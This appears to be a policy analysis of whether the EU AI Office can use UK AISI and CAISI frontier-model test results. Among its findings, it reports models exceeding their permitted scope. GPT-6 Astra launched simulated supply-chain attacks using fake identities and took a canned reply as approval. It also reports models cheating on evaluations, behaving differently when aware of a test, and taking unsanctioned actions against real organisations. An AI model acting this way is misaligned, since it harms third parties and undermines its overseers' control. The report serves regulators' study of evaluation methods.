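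| What the regulator needs | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation that the test took place | Public | Shared on request |
| Name of the model | Public | Shared on request |
| Exact checkpoint tested | Shared on request | Shared on request |
| Whether safeguards were on or off | Public | Shared on request |
| Description of the tasks | Public | Shared on request |
| What counted as success | Public | Shared on request |
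| Number of runs and failures | Public | Shared on request |
| Full prompts, tools and computing budget | Shared on request | Unavailable |
| Complete logs | Shared on request | Unavailable |
| Test environment, for repeating the test | Shared on request | Unavailable |
| Developer's comments on the findings | Shared on request | Shared on request |
| Developer's rights to review or withhold findings | Shared on request | Shared on request |

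## Whether the tests cover the risks the EU must address

A test would help the AI Office only with the risk it measured, even if the office could read it in full. UK AISI and CAISI have both published detailed work on cyberattacks. UK AISI has also tested models for chemical and biological knowledge, behaviour that could escape human control, and persuasion. Both institutes have published much less on fundamental rights, and neither appears to have published a test on nuclear weapons.

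### The EU's list

Article 3 of the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And the harm must be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on a model.

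Nobody could design a test from a definition that broad. Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues (2025), in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, therefore name four risks that signatories must always examine:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: a model helps to cause an attack or accident, for instance by making a weapon easier for a novice to build.
- Cyber offence: a model enables large, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
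- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.
- Harmful manipulation: someone uses a model to distort what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

Providers must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Code's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health or democratic processes, and sexual images of children. Each provider works out which of these apply to its model. It must take into account relevant findings from bodies such as the international network of AI safety institutes, if the AI Office has endorsed them for that purpose, so foreign work can influence which risks a provider examines.

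A systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, which makes the wider list less demanding. A provider could argue that biased career advice is an ordinary defect, because much weaker models give it too. The AI Office could answer that the bias becomes systemic once an advanced agent sifts job applications for thousands of employers, and the Code does list discriminatory bias as a possible source of systemic risk. It would be much harder for a provider to argue that the four named risks are not specific to advanced capabilities.

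### What the institutes have published

The two institutes overlap most on cyber offence. In July 2026 they jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Breaking through it takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. NIST released this result a month after CAISI paused publication, so the pause evidently allowed some exceptions.

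UK AISI has published far more than CAISI on chemistry and biology. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two private question sets, Chemistry QA and Biology QA, with more than 280 open-ended questions each. Experts with doctorates scored 48% on the chemistry set and 38% on the biology set, and by 2025 the best models were beating them by up to 60%. Another UK AISI study is more useful to a regulator, because a model can know a lot of biology without being much help to a terrorist. In that study, non-experts tried to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions, compared with those using only the internet. Evaluators call this kind of difference "uplift".

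CAISI's joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 included some biology. For chemistry, Scale AI worked with CAISI to develop DualChem, a set of 600 questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale ran about 30 models on it. The models answered about half the questions correctly, and usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. CAISI is also working on methods, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on a draft. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that a recent executive order directs agencies to use instead of AI.

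UK AISI is well ahead in testing for loss of control. Success rates in its self-replication tests, which check whether a model can copy itself to other computers, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

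The closest American equivalent tests whether an outsider can hijack an AI agent with malicious instructions. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey such instructions. This covers only part of the risk, since a model that resists all hijacking could still disobey its developer. CAISI has helped write ten voluntary practices for handling agents that act without instruction, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, but these are guidance for developers and include no model tests.

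Outside the four named risks, the published work is patchy. UK AISI took part in a 2025 international exercise that tested, among other things, whether agents leak sensitive information. UK AISI has also studied whether chatbots misinform voters, and its methods include randomised trials of emotional dependence on AI. CAISI has measured how much Chinese models censor their answers.

In the table, "tested" means that an institute has measured the risk fairly directly. "Partly tested" means that it has measured one aspect of the risk or done only limited work. "Not found" refers only to public work, and either government may well have tested models for nuclear knowledge in secret.

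| Risk on the EU's list | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Tested: Chemistry QA | Partly tested: DualChem |
| Biological | Tested: virus recovery study | Partly tested: joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Radiological and nuclear | Not found | Not found |
| Cyber offence | Tested: Zero Energy | Tested: joint test of Kimi K3 |
| Loss of control | Tested: GPT-6 Astra supply-chain simulations | Partly tested: DeepSeek hijacking test |
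| Harmful manipulation | Tested: 2026 persuasion study | Not found |
| Fundamental rights | Partly tested: 2025 joint agent exercise | Partly tested: Kimi K2 Thinking censorship test |
| Public health, apart from weapons | Partly tested: emotional dependence trials | Not found |
| Society as a whole | Partly tested: voter information study | Not found |

### The persuasion study

Relying on US and UK tests is harder to justify for manipulation than for cyber offence, because persuasion depends on language and culture. UK AISI's main evidence is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), which AISI researchers and university colleagues released in June 2026 and later extended. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 text conversations.

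In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100. They then chatted, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI model or a human who tried to change their mind, and rated the position again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

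The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points further than the control conversations did, and the AI models moved it another 4.6 points. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them, but their results did not improve significantly. The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed. The researchers think the models win largely by making more factual claims, about 37 per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. The claims did not need to be true, and participants mostly could not tell which ones were.

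The fourth experiment gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, while Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

When the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. No effect on donations was detectable about four and a half months after the donation experiment.

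The design suits the EU's purposes quite well, since the Code is especially concerned with multi-turn conversations and with people who do not realise they are being influenced. An AI Office official could reasonably treat the study as a warning about frontier models in Europe. The size of the effect is harder to transfer, because every participant spoke fluent English and every policy question was British. UK AISI's earlier research has the same limit. Its *How do AI models persuade?* describes experiments with 19 models and more than 700 political issues, but the nearly 77,000 participants were in the UK, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025).

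There is some reason to expect similar results elsewhere. The AI's advantage held on all ten policy questions and in 45 of the 49 groups of participants the researchers compared. If the advantage comes from the sheer number of claims the AI makes, a model should have it in any language it writes fluently. This is still a guess for languages such as Hungarian or Maltese, and neither institute has published a test of it.

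The study also leaves out much of what the Code means by manipulation. The models relied on giving information, so the results provide little evidence about deliberate deception or personalised targeting. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that paid participants will sit through a long conversation that most voters would never start. European officials can recheck the statistics because the data and code are public, but UK AISI's policy prevents the researchers from sharing more than 24 example transcripts.

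### How London and Washington set the mandates

UK AISI's official mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, which could cover almost everything on the EU's list. The British government narrowed the institute's focus in February 2025, when it renamed the institute, announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and set up a new team on criminal misuse. This narrower focus probably explains much of the gap on fundamental rights. But the institute's work is broader than the word "security" in its new name suggests, since it published its persuasion and voter studies after the change.

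The American change went further. In June 2025 the Commerce Department told the renamed CAISI to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. So if the AI Office relies on a CAISI report that an American model is safe, it is relying on a body whose job includes resisting European rules that Washington considers excessive.

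In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its framework for managing AI risks. Both topics are relevant to the EU's wider list of risks. The White House also directed CAISI to evaluate the most advanced Chinese models and publish the results. NIST lists further tasks under the plan, including assessing international competition, malign foreign influence, and how widely people use foreign AI.

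CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025 reflected these priorities. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on security, but also on performance, cost, popularity and how often they repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. One American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the report made clear that "American AI dominates".

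A European regulator has little use for the price comparison but could use more of the report than Lutnick's comment suggests. When the testers applied a common trick for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. European testers can download the model and check this. The popularity figures are also relevant, because the EU's definition of systemic risk includes reach, and downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

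CAISI has also published findings that favour a Chinese developer. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that DeepSeek V4 was more cost-efficient than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Politics seems to influence what CAISI chooses to test more than how it measures the results. For the AI Office, this mostly means gaps in coverage, since the US government has not asked CAISI to test whether American models discriminate against Europeans.

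### Languages, rights and infrastructure

The EU has 24 official languages, and the Commission's research centre wants benchmarks to reflect that diversity, according to the online outlet Pulse-Z. Testing a model in one language can miss how it behaves in another. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English. CAISI also tested the model in Spanish and Arabic, so the evaluation covered two official EU languages, English and Spanish. UK AISI's RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems admit to being AI, covers five languages.

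The language of a test matters much less for measuring what a model can do than for measuring its safeguards. A criminal in Lyon can write to a model in English, so an English test of the model's capabilities will capture most of the danger. But an English test of its safeguards can miss weaknesses, because the same criminal can switch to Maltese if the filters work less well in it. Joint multilingual exercises have begun to examine how well safeguards work in different languages.

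Part of the gap on fundamental rights is outside the AI Office's main job. When a bank uses AI to refuse loans unfairly, the Act's rules on high-risk systems apply to the finished product, and national authorities mostly enforce them. Other harms start in the model itself. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. A developer's choice of training data and safety training determines whether a model can produce them, and the images can then appear wherever people use the model. UK AISI works with experts to prevent such images, so its remit overlaps with Europe's here, but it has no comparable programme on discrimination.

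Other jurisdictions are unlikely to produce many test results on rights for the EU to use. Of the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only the EU legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated.

The case for a separate European test of infrastructure is weaker. The Kimi K3 assessment included 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs code from websites in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never used any of these flaws to run its own code, while the most capable models did so with 20 of the 41 on average. Europeans use Chrome too, so this result is as relevant to the EU as to the US. Testing a model on a particular Danish tax system or German rail network would help the operators find flaws to repair, but it would add less to a regulator's knowledge of what the model can do.

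European networks could still be easier or harder to attack than the simulated ones. Like Zero Energy, the network in the Kimi K3 test had no defenders. It was also built with a route for the attacker, and the test did not penalise models for setting off alarms. A hospital with old software and one overworked technician may resemble this network quite closely, but a large bank probably does not.

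### Are the gravest risks the same everywhere?

A supporter of shared testing could accept all these gaps but say they matter little. Instructions for making a pathogen are equally usable in any country, and the disease would spread across borders. Thurnherr and colleagues argue that national frameworks alone cannot deal with such shared risks. The Code's list of four named risks takes international approaches into account, which helps explain why it matches the institutes' work so well. On this view, the AI Office already gets the most help with the risks where a mistake would kill the most people, and can use its small staff for the rest.

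This argument is persuasive for biological weapons and cyberattacks, where the British work is extensive and mostly applies regardless of who the victims are. It is less persuasive for loss of control, because the AI Office would rely almost entirely on one institute. It is also weaker for manipulation, because swaying people on a set of British policy questions is different from influencing an election in Slovakia. Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* reported in July 2026 that governments were starting to converge on cyber risks but had barely begun to map the broader ones.

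The argument also depends on the AI Office having more freedom to rank risks than the law gives it. A provider that has thoroughly examined the risk from bioweapons must still look for systemic risks to fundamental rights, and the Office must check that it did. Harm to rights may be far more likely than a catastrophe, even if each case is less serious.

Two governments can also accept the same test result but disagree about how to respond. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that each side may want to set risk thresholds according to its own priorities and tolerance for risk. For example, British officials might accept a model that multiplies a novice's odds of writing feasible virus instructions by 4.7 if its safeguards are strong, while the AI Office might not. The Office could still use the British figure, but it would have to decide for itself how much risk is acceptable in Europe.

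## Whether a test result holds for the model sold in Europe

A US or UK test can cover the right risk and still mislead the AI Office, because the testers examined one version of a model under one set of conditions. A customer in Bratislava may use a later version, write to it in Slovak, and have filters turned on that the testers had switched off. Some of these differences make the model look more dangerous than it is in Europe, and others make it look safer.

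### Which version the testers had

Two British tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, show how quickly a result can go out of date. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack that starts with exploring a company's network and ends with complete control of it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, in 3 of 10 runs. In May, UK AISI tested a newer checkpoint, which finished in 6 of 10 runs, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). Both checkpoints were called Mythos Preview, so an official could not tell from the name alone which one a result described.

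The newer checkpoint also finished 3 of 10 runs of "Cooling Tower", a simulation with industrial equipment that no model had completed before. In April, UK AISI had warned against drawing strong conclusions from the earlier version's failure on this simulation, because the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. A regulator who took the failure as reassurance despite the warning would have been wrong within about a month.

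ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September 2026, after months of talks. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. ENISA's results would therefore describe the older model.

Developers also change a model's safeguards after a test. OpenAI checks GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks (tricks for getting past safeguards) that testers found in earlier rounds, so the jailbreak that UK AISI's team found in six hours may no longer work on OpenAI's chatbot. But blocking that jailbreak doesn't show that the same team would need longer to find another. Capability results usually stay valid for longer, since a developer has little reason to make its next version less capable.

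### What ten runs can show

The increase from 30% to 60% between the two Mythos results could be due to chance. Ten runs is a small sample, and a model with a true success rate of 45% could easily produce either score.

A Wilson interval gives the range of underlying success rates that reasonably fit a result. For n runs, with a share p of them successful and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two ends of the interval are:

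(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The 95% Wilson interval for 3 of 10 runs is (0.49 ± 0.34) ÷ 1.38, or about 11% to 60%. For 6 of 10 it is (0.79 ± 0.36) ÷ 1.38, or about 31% to 83%. There can be a real difference even when intervals overlap, so Fisher's exact test is used to compare the two results directly. If the checkpoints were equally good, there would be about a 37% chance of a gap at least this large.

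The table applies the same formula to other British results. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comes from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

| Model | Simulation | Runs finished | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 6–51% |
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, May | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
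| Mythos Preview, May | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

A regulator can conclude that both Mythos checkpoints can take over a small, weakly defended network without human help, because one genuine success is enough to show that. The regulator may also be concerned about attackers who try repeatedly. If a model succeeds 30% of the time, it has an 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts. Even at 11%, the bottom of the April interval, the chance is 44%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that nobody notices the failed ones.

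The regulator cannot conclude that the May checkpoint is twice as good, or that it would break into 60% of European companies. The interval covers only random variation between runs of this simulation, and doesn't account for the defenders on real networks. The Cooling Tower result is further evidence that the newer checkpoint improved, but it doesn't show by how much. To distinguish a true success rate of 30% from one of 60% four times out of five, testers would need roughly 42 runs of each checkpoint. At $168 a run, the median price for GPT-6.2 Astra in Zero Energy, that would cost about $7,000 per checkpoint.

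Small samples make rankings unreliable too. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones one fewer time than Mythos Preview did in April, but on UK AISI's expert-level set of narrower cyber tasks it scored slightly higher, 71.4% to 68.6%. An official would learn very little from either comparison about which model is more dangerous.

### What the model can do and what Europeans can get from it

UK AISI's September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra took place in a simulation, and its results can easily be mistaken for a forecast for European users. The institute gave Astra a security task and limited which systems it could attack. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra went beyond those limits, and 29.2% of its runs ended in a successful supply-chain attack. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never managed one. Such an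 attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

The testers had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters that OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity. The result therefore shows that Astra can carry out such an attack, and will sometimes do so without being asked when nothing stops it. European customers get Astra with its safeguards on, and the British figure doesn't show how often these would prevent an attack. The rate would fall to about 3% if the safeguards stopped nine attacks in ten, or to about 15% if they stopped half. The Office would have to test the version on sale to find out the actual rate.

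That version also varies between users. OpenAI trained Astra so that it can refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. According to TRT Haber, OpenAI also requires an extra security review before giving customers wider access to GPT-6.2 Astra. A European tester with an ordinary account would probably see neither the strictest nor the most permissive behaviour, so the Office would need to know which settings apply to which users.

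No criminal was directing Astra in these runs, so even a Belgian company that asked for a routine security check could get an attack on somebody else's software. UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked other systems. It often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. A real customer might have said no, which is another reason the attack rate may not carry over to Europe.

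OpenAI's own tests ranked the models in the opposite order. In its system card, the safety document it published with Astra, OpenAI reported that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, produced 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. The two results could both be right, because UK AISI drew on earlier incidents to look for a particular kind of failure, while OpenAI looked at a large amount of its own everyday work. Astra may behave better on everyday tasks and worse in the rare situation where an attack would help it finish a task. A regulator who had seen only one of these results would misjudge how Astra behaves in the other situation.

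### Tools, time and money

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run solved Zero Energy in just over five hours, the time quoted in press reports, and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. If UK AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, GPT-6 Astra would have failed at least half the time. Readers would then have thought the newer model could do something the older one mostly couldn't, when the clearest difference between them is speed and cost.

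Testers also limit how many tokens a model may use. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and developers charge for them. In April, UK AISI allowed Mythos Preview 100 million tokens per run of The Last Ones, and the model was still improving at that limit. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. That estimate used a limit of only 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI later found that raising such limits changes both a model's measured ability and how fast the leading models seem to improve. A European team on a small budget could therefore accurately report that a model had failed a task that British testers had watched it complete.

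A token limit that is sensible for one model can be far too low for the next. In an international exercise in July 2025, two open models gained almost nothing from using more than 1 million tokens. A European team that had adopted 1 million tokens as its standard limit would have badly underestimated Mythos Preview nine months later.

Test results also depend on the tools the model has and the system it attacks. UK AISI thinks better software around the model, or a human guiding it, could improve on the Zero Energy results, and it did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker. Other conditions made the test easier. The testers had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login details, because it did not work well in their set-up. The simulated company also kept everything on its own premises, while most real organisations rely partly on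 cloud services. Some of these conditions could make the results understate what the models can do in a real attack and others could make them overstate it, and the published run counts are not enough to tell which effect is larger.

Even the gap between two models depends on the task. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra a range of real-world hacking tasks. According to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on easy tasks was 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 63% for GPT-6 Astra, while on medium tasks it was 15% and 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol completed some of these tasks even though it never solved Zero Energy. An all-or-nothing test like Zero Energy can miss smaller attacks that an older model, perhaps still on sale in Europe, can already carry out.

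### How the testers keep score

UK AISI defines cheating as taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach a goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of cyber test runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). UK AISI points out that a model that exploits a flaw in the test can seem to have a skill it lacks.

Two teams could publish different scores for the same runs. Suppose a model reaches its goal in 50 of 100 runs and cheats in 12 of those 50. Its score is 50% if the testers count those 12 runs as successes, 38% if they count them as failures, and 43% if they leave them out.

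The best scoring rule depends on what the regulator wants to know. If the question is how dangerous the model is, a shortcut that would also work on a real company's network should probably count as a success, because real attackers don't follow rules. A shortcut that works only because of a bug in the simulation should not count. If the question is whether the model respects limits, the 12 runs matter most. The AI Office would need to know the testers' scoring rule before comparing a British result with an American one.

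The way a tester scores refusals also affects the result. Martino Lena points out that when OpenAI measured GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the tasks it refused. This is the more cautious choice, because counting refusals as failures would make a dangerous model that was trained to refuse look incapable. But it may overstate the model's abilities. A regulator who compared OpenAI's figure with one from a tester that counted refusals as failures could mistake a difference in scoring for a difference between models.

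### Models that notice the test

UK AISI considers "simulation awareness" the main limitation of its supply-chain results for Astra, meaning that the model may have acted differently once it noticed signs that its environment wasn't real. A model that notices a test can behave either better or worse than it would in real use. In the July 2025 exercise, an agent invented a false identity and used it to apply for an American social security number, describing the task as an exercise with a fictional character. It might have refused if it had thought the application was real. A European official therefore can't correct for simulation awareness simply by assuming that the true risk is higher than the measured one.

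It is also hard to hide a test from a capable agent. UK AISI ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). OpenClaw still identified the institute by name, inferred who its human operator was and worked out some of the institute's research activities.

UK AISI recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, so at least some models take unsanctioned action outside simulations too. The actions happened in 10 of the 122 runs of a single cybersecurity challenge in July 2026. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its cyber classifiers, took the other two. But according to OpenAI, nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that neither model was on commercial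 sale in the configuration the institute used. A rate of 10 in 122 would therefore be a poor estimate for European customers.

### When several governments test the same model

The international network of AI safety institutes has published three joint exercises. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from the American company Meta. The Singaporean institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how their results differed.

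Singapore at first measured the model's accuracy at 89.9% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States. This meant the model made almost three times as many mistakes in Singapore's test as in the American one. The teams shared their code and logs and found that the gap arose because they had used different methods to extract the model's answers from its text and different limits on how much it could write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

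The second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions with no answer. The American team scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3. The gap arose largely because the Americans chose to ask the model to reason step by step and spent longer refining their instructions. An AI Office that received only the British score would have underestimated what the model could do with better prompting.

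The second exercise, published in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, says that Singapore, Japan and Britain led the exercise, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also taking part. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which compares the institutes' roles, found that Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages on its own platform. This removed many of the differences that had caused trouble in the pilot, but the language tests therefore showed less about how other teams' results would vary.

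The same countries and the European Commission took part in the third exercise, published in July 2025. The United States did not, although Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists it as attending the network's meeting that month. Adan and colleagues record an American absence only from this exercise, but the Australian account of the second exercise doesn't mention the United States either. The three institutes that ran the third exercise's cyber tests still used American code for one benchmark, a version of Cybench written by CAISI. The AI Office can therefore learn from recent joint work with the British, but the network's clearest public comparison of American and British methods is a pilot from 2024.

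The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that the AI Office took part with UK AISI and Australia. They tested two unnamed open models on Cybench (40 hacking tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks), changing one setting at a time. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the choice of benchmark affected success most. Rewording the instructions or removing a single tool made no significant difference, so a regulator needn't reject a foreign result over every small change in method. Repeated attempts mattered more, because one model solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. A team that tried each task only once would have produced a partly random list of the tasks the model could solve.

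The other half of the exercise tested whether two agents avoided fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. One agent acted safely in about 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other in 14% to 35%. On average, results were slightly safer in English, but this was true of only one of the two agents. The only other official EU language in the exercise was French. A British test of safeguards in English is therefore a poor guide to how well the same safeguards work in Polish, and it isn't clear whether it would overstate or understate their effectiveness.

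Scoring also became less reliable in some languages. Two AI models graded the agents' behaviour, and people checked the grades. The people disagreed with one AI grader on 15% to 36% of tasks and with the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The AI graders were usually more lenient than the people. In one case, they classified a task as harmless even though it required the agent to move money out of stolen accounts. To find out whether a model is safe in Maltese, the AI Office will need Maltese speakers to check at least some of the results.

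## Whether American and British testing will stay available

In early September 2026, OpenAI released a model that UK AISI had already tested, and Anthropic released one that it had withheld from the institute. The AI Office had no say in either decision. It can base its plans on British tests only if it has some idea of how often they won't happen, and why.

### What a British result depends on

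The AI Office will get a British test result only if four conditions hold: the developer hands over its model; the White House tolerates this; UK AISI has the remit, money and staff to run the test; and the British government shares what it finds. If each condition held nine times in ten, independently of the others, the Office would get results for about two models in three. In practice the conditions affect one another. For example, the White House can put pressure on several developers at once, so the Office might get every result for months and then none.

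Developers can refuse testing because it is voluntary, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that changing this would take legislation. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote on X that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth", according to TNW. He wants governments to make independent testing compulsory. But a British law might achieve less than he hopes, because if the White House told an American company not to comply, Britain could keep the model off its own market but would still have no model to test.

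The UK AI Security Institute's budget looks like the most secure part of American and British testing. The extra £120 million in the autumn Budget is for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The institute's legal position is weaker because it is a directorate, a division of a government department, according to its website. Ministers can therefore change its priorities without asking Parliament, as they did in 2025 when they told it not to focus on bias.

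The institute could also keep its funding but do fewer of the tests that interest EU regulators. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to help build a British industry of private AI testers and to do more research on subjects such as tracing what AI agents do. They note that doing less pre-release testing would free up staff for this. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has also given the institute more work. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says that the institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and that Burnham has offered developers the institute's help with independent evaluation.

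In the same announcement, on 30 November, Burnham said he was opening up the institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. He didn't mention the EU or promise anyone unpublished results. Britain also has a reason to be careful with Brussels. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit describes the institute as part of Britain's attempt to play a different political role from the EU, which has regulated technology companies aggressively. If American officials believed that sending a model to London would give a European regulator evidence, they would have another reason to withhold it. Britain would therefore risk most by sharing results on unreleased American models, which would help the AI Office most.

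### The June export restrictions

In June 2026, the US government temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, cutting off foreign users, according to TNW. A Bloomberg report in Business Standard says the measure blocked the release of Anthropic's latest models to any foreign national. Read literally, that would include foreigners living in the United States.

The US government lifted its controls on Fable 5 in July. The date for Mythos 5 is less clear, but UK AISI was running that model in July and ENISA began testing it in September. The US government therefore either eased the restrictions within weeks or made exceptions for friendly governments.

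If an export ban kept Europeans from using a model, the AI Office would have less need to know how well the model's safeguards work, although criminals elsewhere could still use it against European targets. A restriction that applied only to foreign testers would be worse for the Office, because Europeans could then be using a model that no government in Europe had examined.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

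UK AISI was not among the approved partners that received Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. According to TNW, the Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations got access.

The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, has since confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* reports that Anthropic, when announcing Mythos 5.1, said it was coordinating with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access as soon as possible. Anthropic has not publicly explained why it left out the British. The claim that American companies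 are turning protectionist comes from unnamed British officials who spoke to the Financial Times.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* identifies Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, and its stated purpose was to secure American systems before partners saw the models, according to Mint. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

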